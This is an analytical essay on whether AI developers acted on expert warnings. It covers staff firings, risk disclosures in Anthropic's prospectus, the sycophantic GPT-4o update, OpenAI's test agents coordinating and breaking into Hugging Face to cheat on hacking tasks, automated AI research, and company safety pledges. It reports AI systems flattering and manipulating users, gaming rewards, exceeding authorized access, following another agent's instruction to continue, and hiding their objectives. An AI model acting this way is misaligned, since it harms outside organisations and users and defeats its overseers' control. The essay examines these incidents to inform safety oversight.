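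Nobody disputes that OpenAI fired them or that Korbak's job involved talking to METR. The dispute is over whether they broke the rules and whether OpenAI would have fired others for the same conduct. Outsiders cannot judge either without seeing the rules, the messages and how the company treated similar cases. OpenAI may have good reasons to keep personnel files private, but its silence leaves employees unsure what is allowed.

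A similar dispute followed when OpenAI fired two other safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, in April 2024. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* reported that the company accused them of leaking information. Aschenbrenner later said that the supposed leak was a planning document he had shared with outside researchers for comment. He also said OpenAI told him it was firing him, rather than just warning him, because of a memo he had written about the company's security. These two disputes don't prove retaliation, but they give staff a reason to be careful about whom they talk to, even if OpenAI was right both times.

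### The warning in Anthropic's prospectus

Before selling shares to the American public, a company must publish a prospectus describing its business and risks. In its prospectus, made public on October 26, 2026, Anthropic warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Nolan reports that the company also acknowledges this concern exists "within our organization". About 94 of the document's roughly 300 pages cover risks, including ordinary financial ones.

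These words are weak evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believe, because the company has a legal reason to disclose risks. US rules require a company to describe the material factors that make its shares risky. If it leaves out something important, investors who lose money can sue the company, its directors, the officers who signed the filing and the banks that sold the shares. Investors can rarely sue over a warning about something that never happened. A board could therefore publish the same sentence whether it put the chance of catastrophe at one in a million or one in four.

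Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, notes that every company has to list its risks, but that none in modern history had gone to such extremes. This comparison has some value, but it is limited because most companies going public do not make a product that anyone expects to end the world. The prospectus for OpenAI's planned share offering will be a better comparison.

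The prospectus is strong evidence of what the company knew, for much the same legal reason. The company's officers and directors must sign it, so none of them can later claim not to have known of the danger. Its statements about past events are especially useful because a company can be sued for getting them wrong. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. One model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then collected more credentials and viewed someone's personal information. Anthropic added that it found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks or trying to evade oversight.

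Anthropic also told investors that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure alignment "may decline as a result". It warned that capabilities may advance faster than its safety measures. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026), the company said it prioritizes safety, but that the returns on its safety spending are unclear and it must keep releasing models to compete. Anthropic clearly described a conflict between safety and competition, but did not thereby admit to having compromised safety.

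In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Anthropic's S-1 understates the danger, mentions existential risk only briefly, and is written to make Anthropic sound like a normal company. If so, the company's lawyers had a reason to include the warning and its bankers had a reason to keep it short, however worried its leaders are.

### Whether the warnings are marketing

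Coxon anticipated the suspicion that frightening talk helps to sell AI. "This is not a marketing stunt," he wrote in the post quoted by Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). He added that executives and senior researchers tone down their language for the press and express more fear in private. If he is right, they are doing the opposite of what we would expect if the warnings were marketing, but outsiders have only his account of the private conversations.

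Coxon's finances are evidence that he is sincere. He left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested, when the company was heading for a public offering that could value it at almost $2 trillion. However, he still owns shares in OpenAI, so he would gain if alarm about AI made investors keener on the whole industry. Leaving also made him famous, and his post had more than 115 million views within a day or so.

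Other employees can offer only assurances. Drake Thomas of Anthropic wrote that he would "burn my equity to the ground" for a 1 percent better chance of survival and that colleagues were "actually just fucking scared". Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) asked whether they would really give up their equity once the share offering brought in billions. The question is fair, but giving up shares would not in itself make anyone safer, so keeping them does not show that the fear is fake.

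Investors do not seem to be buying shares because of the warnings. One chief investment officer told Axios that he was far less worried about AI ending humanity than about operational or security failures (*AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, 2026). That weakens the idea that extinction talk raises a company's value. It also means such talk has done the companies little harm with investors, so it did not take much courage.

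A company can still benefit from warnings that its employees sincerely mean, because a reputation for caution could attract customers and researchers. The State of AI argues that talking about existential risk had little downside for Anthropic for years and helped distinguish it from competitors. The accusation that warnings are marketing is therefore more plausible against companies than against individual researchers, and least plausible against those who resign.

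Insiders can be sincere and still be wrong. The computer scientist Cal Newport, a skeptic, recalls hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that runaway self-improvement was only months away, but it did not happen in that time (Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*). People who work on a technology every day may see its progress early, but they are also surrounded by others who expect it to transform the world.

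### Who speaks and who stays silent

Every collection of insider testimony so far has left out most insiders. Palisade, which campaigns about AI risk, gathered its videos to publicize concern. Most of the employees who replied to Coxon's post agreed with him. Anna Wang of Anthropic, who had also worked at DeepMind, called his view "a common sentiment amongst my peers", but people tend to know colleagues who think as they do.

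Employees' silence is hard to interpret. Some surely think the warnings are wrong. Others may agree with them but fear for their jobs, shares or visas, or believe they can do more good by quietly working on the problem. Resignations can be ambiguous too. When Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, left in February 2026, he warned of a "world in peril" and quoted poets, and commentators had to guess how much AI safety had to do with his decision (NDTV's *Anthropic's Head Of AI Safety Quits, Warns Of 'World In Peril'*).

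Concern appears to extend well beyond the people who make headlines. By early September, more than 1,300 employees had signed the July statement asking for ways to slow down, according to Nolan, and industry respondents to the AI Impacts survey gave a median risk of at least 5 percent. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counts at least four occasions since 2023 when people more senior than Coxon said much the same. Neither the signatures nor the survey measures what share of a frontier developer's staff thinks the company is behaving recklessly, as Coxon alleged.

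An outside body could anonymously survey all the technical staff at each company, with the company promising not to try to identify respondents. The most useful questions would be about events, such as how often respondents had seen managers overrule a safety objection to a launch. Employees can answer those from memory, without guessing the odds of extinction.

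## Three designs experts warned about and what developers did

By its own account, OpenAI approved an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, despite doubts among its own testers. It began releasing the update on April 24, 2025, and started withdrawing it four days later because the model flattered people. Flattery is a much smaller danger than human extinction, but OpenAI documented the decision unusually well, so outsiders can use it to check each part of the charge that developers ignore expert warnings. Autonomous agents and automated AI research are closer to what worried experts fear, but the evidence about them is harder to interpret.

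### The GPT-4o update

Researchers call this kind of flattery sycophancy. A sycophantic model praises a poor business plan or agrees with a mistaken belief because that is what the user wants to hear. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the updated model also fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The cause lay in how developers refine a model after it has learned from text. The model writes answers to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the higher-rated answers more likely. The score combines signals such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether people like it. For this update, OpenAI added ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the score. People click thumbs-up because an answer helped them, but also because it was pleasant to read, and training rewards the answer the same way in either case.

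A small change in how much user approval counts toward the total score can change which answer scores higher. In an invented example, someone asks about a weak business plan. A candid answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.6 for user approval, and a flattering answer scores 0.7 and 0.9. If approval makes up 10 percent of the total score, the candid answer wins by 0.78 to 0.72. If approval makes up 30 percent, the flattering answer wins by 0.76 to 0.74, and training pushes the model toward flattery.

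OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. It believes that together they weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

Outside researchers had warned about this. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, found that people sometimes preferred a well-written flattering answer to a correct one. In November 2024 Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained models on simulated thumbs-up feedback, and the models learned to manipulate users. Even when only 2 percent of the simulated users were susceptible, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving normally with everyone else. This warning concerned the same signal that OpenAI added five months later. It isn't clear whether the people preparing the update had read this research, but OpenAI says it had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o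 "for a while".

The warning from inside the company was much vaguer. Some expert testers said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. Others were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI's launch checks didn't include a test for sycophancy. The other tests looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users. The company weighed the testers' unease against these results and launched the new version.

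The programmer Willison (2025) thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and the user trial over its testers. The trial was a particularly poor check because it measured much the same thing as the new training signal. If people enjoy flattery, a trial that measures what they enjoy will favor the model that flatters them.

OpenAI calls the launch "the wrong call". In its defense, testers may often feel uneasy about models that turn out to be fine, and a developer that stopped every launch over a vague feeling might never release anything. OpenAI doesn't make this argument, and it hasn't published how often its testers' unease turns out to be unfounded.

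OpenAI responded quickly. By Sunday, April 27, it could see that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed ChatGPT's standing instructions to the model. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to test for sycophancy before launches, to let some users try certain models early, and to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch even when the metrics look good. Under that last rule, the testers' doubts might have been enough to block this launch.

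Researchers had predicted this harm, at least the flattery. OpenAI's account does not establish whether anyone was seriously harmed in those few days, but many people could have been affected, since 500 million were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI also had a safer design available, because the previous version still worked, though it may have been slightly less popular. Making a model less agreeable can have a commercial cost. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o altogether in August 2025, so many users complained that the company brought it back for paying customers within days.

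### The arguments against autonomous agents

The warnings about agents concern a whole class of products, which no company can withdraw in a day. Three papers gave these warnings before the events of 2026, and their proposals would prohibit different things.

Michael Cohen, Bengio, Russell and two co-authors published the most formal argument, *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, in Science in April 2024. They start with a system that developers train to collect as much reward as possible over a long period, while people can withhold the reward if they dislike what it does. A system that plans well enough would find that it could collect more by controlling the reward itself and preventing people from interfering, so its best plan would be to do that if it ever got the chance.

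Cohen and colleagues doubt that tests could reveal this tendency in a very capable system. A test that gives the system a real chance to escape is dangerous, and good behavior in a test without that chance shows little. They propose that governments forbid developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planners and control the resources needed to build them.

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, from February 2025, Margaret Mitchell and three co-authors rank AI systems by how much control people hand over to them. The lowest level is models whose answers have no effect on what a program does next, and the highest is systems that write and run their own code without human limits. At each higher level, mistakes can cause harm in more ways and people have fewer chances to catch them. They cite a 1980 incident in which American computers falsely reported a Soviet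 missile attack and people averted disaster by checking other sources. They recommend partially autonomous systems that people continue to supervise. All four authors worked at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents broke into 17 months later.

The same month, Bengio and colleagues argued in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that the danger comes from combining intelligence with goals and the means to act on them. Training a system with rewards can give it bad goals, and so can training it to imitate people, who want to stay alive. They proposed building systems that are intelligent but have no goals.

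They call their alternative "Scientist AI". One part would propose theories that explain the available data and estimate how probable each one is. Another would answer questions by averaging over those theories. Its training would reward accurate explanation and never the effects of its answers on the world, so it should have no reason to steer events.

Averaging matters because the most likely theory can be wrong. Suppose the system gives 95 percent probability to a theory under which an action has a 0.1 percent chance of causing serious harm, and 5 percent to a theory under which the chance is 40 percent. The average is about 2.1 percent, more than twenty times the chance under the likelier theory alone. Bengio and colleagues would use such estimates to check ordinary agents, blocking any action whose estimated chance of harm exceeds a set limit.

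The Scientist AI proposal faces serious objections. Anyone could turn an excellent question-answering system into an agent by repeatedly asking which action would best achieve a goal and then carrying out the answer. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that agents would beat passive tools in the market because they save people the work of acting and can learn from what they try. Nobody has yet built a Scientist AI that matches the leading models, so developers could not have just chosen it in 2025. The research is promising as a way to check agents, but its usefulness has not yet been shown.

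Developers did the opposite. OpenAI had released Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, in January 2025, and both OpenAI and Anthropic released coding agents within the next few months. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff went from copying short pieces of code from a chatbot to having agents write entire files. Between January 2025 and May 2026, AI's share of the approved code at Anthropic rose from low single digits to over 80 percent, as Stan reported.

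Whether this went against the warnings depends on the paper. The agents of 2025 did not plan far better than people, so selling them was compatible with Cohen and colleagues' proposal. Many also asked for permission before important actions, the kind of partial autonomy that Mitchell and colleagues recommend. The agents that OpenAI tested internally in 2026 had much less supervision.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

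OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives most of the following dates. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI staff trace the incident's origins to May 7, when researchers gave an unreleased model tasks that should have been impossible within the limits of its test environment.

- **May 12:** During training, an agent that was supposed to work alone left a message for other agents.
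- **Late May:** An internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission.
- **July 5:** After the agents' activity caused an outage, OpenAI opened a security investigation and closed some of the routes they had used. It then resumed testing.
- **July 8:** The agents were communicating and reaching the internet again.
- **July 11:** They broke into Hugging Face's systems.
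- **July 16:** Hugging Face disclosed the break-in.
- **July 19:** A security alert led OpenAI to discover what its agents were doing. It connected them to Hugging Face the next day.
- **July 21:** OpenAI publicly took responsibility.

About 1,200 agents had reached the internet, according to Stan. They obtained some private data from Hugging Face and gained extensive access to part of OpenAI's research network. OpenAI said its customers' data was not affected.

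The agents were trying to pass a test of 898 hacking tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. The agents rarely gave up, and they looked for answers in other companies' systems. OpenAI found that one of the training runs behind the main model had reinforced increasingly elaborate cheating, which may have taught the model this approach.

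Some agents refused to take part. One called the activity "clearly unethical" and reasoned, "We won't." Others recognized that they were probably acting without authorization and continued anyway, in one case because another agent had told them to go ahead. Much of the effort was also pointless, because many of the agents already had the answer they needed but wrongly believed that the grading system would require more.

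The incident closely fits part of the prediction by Cohen and colleagues, because systems trained with rewards got around human controls during a test to obtain more reward. The rest of the prediction did not come true. OpenAI's account describes no attempt by the agents to prevent shutdown, and people did shut them down. The incident fits the concerns of Mitchell and colleagues more completely, since the agents were writing and running code with nobody watching closely enough to intervene.

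OpenAI almost certainly knew the general argument, because its staff were among the reviewers of the International AI Safety Report, which discusses loss of control. More seriously, one team had seen the early signs in OpenAI's own systems in late May. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July 5 investigation did not know about the messages or grasp what they meant, so they were deciding whether to resume testing without information the company already had. OpenAI accepts that it should have responded earlier to some of these signals.

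OpenAI could have run the tests more safely. When it disclosed the incident, it called the test environment "tightly controlled", DW reported. It later investigated and found that the tests had run without the monitoring it already used on many other projects. The current version of that monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. Attempts to compromise infrastructure were also over 100 times less common when the company repeated the test with the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT.

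The company wanted to know what its models could do without some safeguards. That justifies removing instructions that make a model hold back, but not leaving out the monitoring, since watching an agent and stopping it when it attacks another company would barely have affected the measurement.

Since then OpenAI has isolated the model responsible and delayed some training. It now requires monitoring for all training and testing in which its stronger models can use tools. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false. The company is also training models to stop when a task is impossible. These measures make agents safer to develop, but OpenAI is still developing them. Bengio would like developers to take a different route, but a company that follows Mitchell and colleagues' advice can still build agents as long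 as people keep real control of them.

### Automated AI research at Anthropic

Agents that write code can also help to build better agents. Good described this feedback loop in 1965, and company employees and leading researchers warned about it in their joint statements of 2026. Anthropic clearly knew of the risk, because it wrote in *When AI builds itself* that fully self-improving AI "might increase the risks of humans losing control over AI systems". According to The Decoder, the same publication says that such AI "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for".

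In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its model Opus 4.6 automating research. METR, an outside group that tests AI models, reviewed the argument in May (METR 2026). It agreed with the conclusion, partly because of evidence from elsewhere, but found Anthropic's own evidence inadequate because the company had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also pointed out that AI could greatly accelerate research well before it could do all of it, a possibility missing from Anthropic's argument.

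By August, Anthropic was reporting such an acceleration. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company said in the public version of a report that AI had sped up its research a good deal, but by less than a factor of two. The private version put the central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR saw both versions and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026).

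The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it as a warning threshold. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and automation is a plausible cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

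### What METR measured

METR published its main findings on November 5, 2026. Its staff had spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and had interviewed about 15 employees. They took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

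The estimate relies partly on an index that combines many test scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the results.

| Measure | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 times also unsurprising |
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
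| Other reasonable ways to analyze the index | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, but thought other factors had probably mattered a good deal in late 2025, as Lorica (2026) also notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

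In informal polls, Anthropic's employees gave a far higher figure for their own productivity, estimating on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR considered this very loose evidence, but the estimate is compatible with a doubling overall. Suppose a 24-week project consists of 12 weeks of work that AI can speed up and 12 weeks of waiting for training runs to finish. If AI makes people 12 times faster, the work takes one week and the project takes 13, so the project goes only about 1.8 times as fast.

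Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025 might instead be a one-time gain from training models to reason through problems in steps, according to the blogger nostalgebraist. In a November 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that dates from 2024, the blogger points out that OpenAI's models also began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models trained this way. Coding agents were not good enough then to have caused that earlier acceleration.

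The lower figure for all developers fits this reading, since the industry has sped up less than Anthropic has. METR's view that factors other than AI were important in late 2025 also fits. METR may have had good reasons to think that AI had become the main cause by October 2026, but readers can't check them. Even if METR is right, better coding agents could double a company's speed without causing an intelligence explosion. Progress would keep accelerating only if *r*, the returns to research effort, stayed above 1.

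METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes this as a sign that time is running out. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, calculates that superintelligence could arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds, but calls this extrapolation naive. METR also reported that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life".

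### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" was removed, including estimates of progress in algorithms, forecasts, and details about possible bottlenecks. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions, but the public has to take them largely on trust.

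Anthropic said it made the redactions because the information could help other developers speed up. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's safety policy, acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's reason is a good one, because publishing ways to speed up research would worsen the race that critics complain about. But the secrecy also benefits Anthropic by protecting its lead and keeping outsiders from challenging its account. A regulator with access to the full evidence could resolve this by checking that account without making the evidence public.

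METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety research and making models more capable. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped that part midway through the project, before METR had reached any conclusion. This omission is harder to explain in the same way, because a competitor could hardly learn how to build a better model from the overall share of computing power spent on safety. That figure would have helped to show whether Anthropic was using the acceleration to make AI safer.

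On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold. It based this on the progress it expected, not on what it had observed in its current models.

The warning about automated research is specific about the practice but much less so about when a company should stop. Anthropic's factor of two is one of the few attempts to define that point. The predicted harm, a loss of control, has not happened. Progress has accelerated, as it would before a loss of control or before a harmless outcome in which progress levels off.

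A safer design is hard to find for automated research, because companies want the same speed that worries critics. In contrast, OpenAI could remove the flattery from GPT-4o and keep a useful chatbot, and it could have monitored its agents and still measured their abilities. A company that automates its research could assign more of its AI workforce to safety, or give outsiders more time to examine each model before the company uses it to build the next, but longer reviews would slow its research.

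### The cases compared

No survey has asked experts whether they share these particular warnings, so the second row relies on what researchers have published.

| Part of the charge | GPT-4o update | Autonomous agents | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts warned of the danger | Yes. Researchers did so clearly, and OpenAI's testers vaguely | Yes, in detail from 2024 | Yes, since 1965 and in detail in 2026 |
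| Experts widely share the warning | Probably, for the link between user approval and flattery | Not for loss of control. Critics on both sides faulted the precautions in July 2026 | Not established. Experts disagree about whether progress would run away |
| It concerned a particular design or practice | Yes, training on users' approval | Yes for agents that run their own code unsupervised. Cohen and colleagues' proposed ban covers only far more capable systems | Yes, but few have said how much automation is too much |
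| The developer knew | Yes, of the general risk and of its testers' unease | Almost certainly of the argument. One OpenAI team also saw early signs that did not reach the leaders in charge | Yes. Anthropic published the warning itself |
| It went ahead without an adequate response | Yes, by OpenAI's own account, though it reversed the decision within days | Yes for the July tests. Disputed for agents in general | It went ahead. Outsiders cannot judge the response without the withheld evidence |

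## Company promises and how far they were kept

It is easier to judge whether a developer did enough if experts said beforehand what it should do. The nearest thing to such a standard is *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), a spring 2023 survey of specialists' views on 50 practices that companies trying to build AGI might adopt.

The team, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), invited 92 people, and 51 replied. About half worked at AI companies, and most of the rest came from universities and nonprofits. The team chose them for their knowledge of AI safety and governance, and admits that it probably favored people it already knew. The results therefore show what specialists wanted, which may differ from what AI researchers in general wanted. Respondents from AI companies supported the practices more strongly than the academics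 did, so the results don't just reflect the views of outsiders.

Seven practices each won the agreement of 98 percent:

- assessing a model's risks before releasing it
- testing it for dangerous capabilities
- having outside auditors examine it
- red teaming, which means having people attack a model to find its weaknesses
- restricting unsafe uses
- monitoring released models and what people do with them
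- reviewing research for possible harm before publishing it

Schuett and colleagues suspect that the abstract wording increased agreement. Someone can support outside audits without saying who chooses the auditor or whether a bad result should stop a launch.

The largest developers now do most of these things in some form. They publish test results with new models, employ red teams, and let some outsiders test models before launch. Smaller companies often do much less. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine companies, gives Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C+ for assessing risk and four of the others an F.

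The specialists supported precautions less strongly for models that a company has not released. On a scale from −2 to 2, testing for dangerous capabilities scored 1.9, while treating internal use of a model like a public launch scored 1.0, or "somewhat agree". A company could have followed all seven of the most popular practices and still had an incident like the one in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test.

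Respondents also backed a more demanding step, which was that a company should pause development if it detects dangerous capabilities. This statement scored 1.6 on average. Company staff averaged 1.4 and everyone else 1.9, though the groups were so small that the difference could be due to chance.

### How a safety framework works

In a safety framework, a company names a dangerous capability, tests new models for it, and commits to particular precautions if a model has it. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones.

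One of Anthropic's thresholds was whether a model could significantly help someone with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. If it could, Anthropic had to add safeguards against misuse and tighten its security so that nobody could easily steal the model.

Anthropic's public log of changes to the policy includes its 2024 plan for those safeguards (Anthropic, 2026). Under the plan, the company would vet any customer who needed looser restrictions. Other AI models would screen requests and answers in real time, and slower checks would look for misuse that the screening had missed. Staff would quickly fix any newly discovered way around the safeguards.

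In May 2025 Anthropic applied these precautions to a new model, Claude Opus 4, because the company's tests couldn't rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, though they hadn't shown that it had.

The weak point of any framework is that the company defines the threshold, runs the tests and interprets the results. A threshold also gives little protection if nobody can tell when a model has crossed it. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that its model Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for automating AI research, but said that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgment than it would like.

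Companies can also rewrite their frameworks. After the first year, Anthropic reported several small failures to follow its own policy, including a round of tests that it finished three days late. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that rushing makes the tests worse. The lapse was trivial and the reason is sensible, but the company fixed the problem by loosening its own rule, which it could do without outside approval.

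Governments have since made parts of this system compulsory. GovAI notes that laws in California, New York and the European Union drew on company frameworks. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. Developers may still change their frameworks if they publish their reasons.

### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul hosted by South Korea and the United Kingdom, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI, Mistral from France, and Zhipu (now called Z.ai) from China. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Each also promised not to develop or deploy any model whose risks it could not keep below the thresholds in that framework.

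The first promise had a deadline, so anyone can check it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all published frameworks in time. xAI had only a draft by then and finished it that August. More than a year after the deadline, the Future of Life Institute found that Z.ai still had no published framework, and the institute's reviewers were urging Mistral to publish a full one.

The second promise is much harder to check, because each company sets its own thresholds and no company has announced crossing one without adequate precautions. The promise made no exception for a company whose competitors continued development, but several signatories have since added one to their own frameworks or dropped the idea of stopping.

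### The promise to pause alone

Anthropic wrote in its first policy that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures could not keep up. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the passage and reports that version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed it.

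Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) relies more on disclosure, committing the company to publish safety goals and regular Risk Reports, some of which outsiders review. It includes an appendix on "Commitments Related to Competitors", which remains in July's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Krishan (2026) reports in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* that Sabina Nong, who led the evidence-gathering for the Index, says Anthropic will now consider such a pause only if its competitors do the same.

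Other companies made similar changes. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Nong told Krishan that Google DeepMind and Meta had both pledged to pause alone and later "voided those commitments entirely".

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, defends it. He believes the old policy was never meant to commit the company to stopping alone, regardless of what its rivals did. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) accepts that people could easily get that impression and that "Anthropic is responsible for that". He also thinks some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work. In April, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, though it would have had that freedom without any policy.

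Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Krishan that the companies have "all broken promises now". "Withdrawn" is more accurate for Anthropic's promise to pause, because there is no known case in which its policy required it to stop and it carried on. Anthropic changed the policy before that happened, which is better than breaking it. But a promise to stop is meant to reassure people about a future time when stopping will be expensive, and it offers little reassurance if the company can cancel it as that time approaches.

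The new policy also makes the accuracy of Anthropic's reports more important, because disclosure now serves much of the purpose that the pause was supposed to serve. METR found that the public version of the August 2026 Risk Report understated the acceleration of AI research, and the policy's reliance on disclosure makes that understatement more serious. In Anthropic's favor, it had also shown METR the private version, and METR was free to publish its objection.

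### Computing power for superalignment

In July 2023, OpenAI made an unusually specific promise to use 20 percent of the computing power it had already secured, over the next four years, for work on controlling superintelligent AI. The superalignment team under Sutskever and Leike was to lead the work.

In May 2024, just after both men left, Fortune reported that the team had never received anything close to that, and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down requests for more computing power. Its sources were about half a dozen anonymous people familiar with the team, but Leike wrote under his own name that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

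OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of its computing power as of July 2023, but didn't say whether the team would get it all at once or a little each year. OpenAI could have kept the promise by giving the team 5 percent of the 2023 amount each year for four years. If the company's computing power had doubled annually over that time, the team's share would have fallen to about 0.6 percent of the total by the fourth year.

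On that reading, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI was behind schedule when the team's leaders left. But OpenAI dissolved the team with more than three years of the promised period left. It said it was spreading the work across its other research groups. Those groups could have received the rest of the computing power, but only the company's records could show whether they did. This is among the best-supported claims that an AI company failed to keep a promise, but the evidence is two years old and incomplete.

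### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute published the fourth edition of its Index in July 2026. Its staff collected evidence on 37 indicators, mostly from public documents, and sent the nine companies a questionnaire, which five returned. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, though not every expert graded every area. The institute averaged the grades for each area, then averaged the areas to get each company's overall score. The highest possible score is 4.3.

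| Company | Overall grade | Score | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F |

The last column covers companies' plans and research for keeping future systems under human control. No company did well on it, which fits Hubinger's statement that Anthropic lacked a plan for superintelligence.

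The sponsor is itself a campaigner and organized both the 2023 pause letter and the 2025 statement against superintelligence. Its indicators include whether a company endorsed the 2025 statement and whether it answered the institute's questionnaire. The panel included Russell and David Krueger, who initiated the 2023 statement on extinction. A panel of people who doubt that AI threatens humanity would presumably have graded existential safety differently, or left it out.

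This probably affects the level of the grades more than the ranking. If the reviewers weighed all the indicators in an area equally, endorsing the 2025 statement would add at most about 0.07 points to a company's overall score. That would be enough to lift OpenAI to a C+ and Anthropic to a B-, since each missed the higher grade by less than 0.05 points, but it would not narrow the gap between Anthropic and Mistral. The small margins are also a reason not to read much into OpenAI's fall from a C+ in the previous edition.

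A bigger problem is that the reviewers could grade companies only on the information available to them. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it is hard to tell whether a company does little or just discloses little, and that it had to assume official reports were true. It could not assess how well companies protect their models from theft, because they rarely disclose this. The evidence also stops on June 3, 2026, so the grades do not reflect the Hugging Face break-in or what companies did afterwards.

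The Index is a fair guide to which companies explain their precautions best. Its grades measure companies against the reviewers' idea of good practice, so a company could get a poor grade without breaking any promise.

### Models held back

The clearest evidence of restraint is Anthropic's decision to keep Mythos, a finished model it could have sold, from the general public. Built in the first half of 2026, Mythos found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and browsers and wrote working attacks for them, sometimes for less than $50 a run. In June Anthropic released Fable 5, a successor with more safeguards, to everyone.

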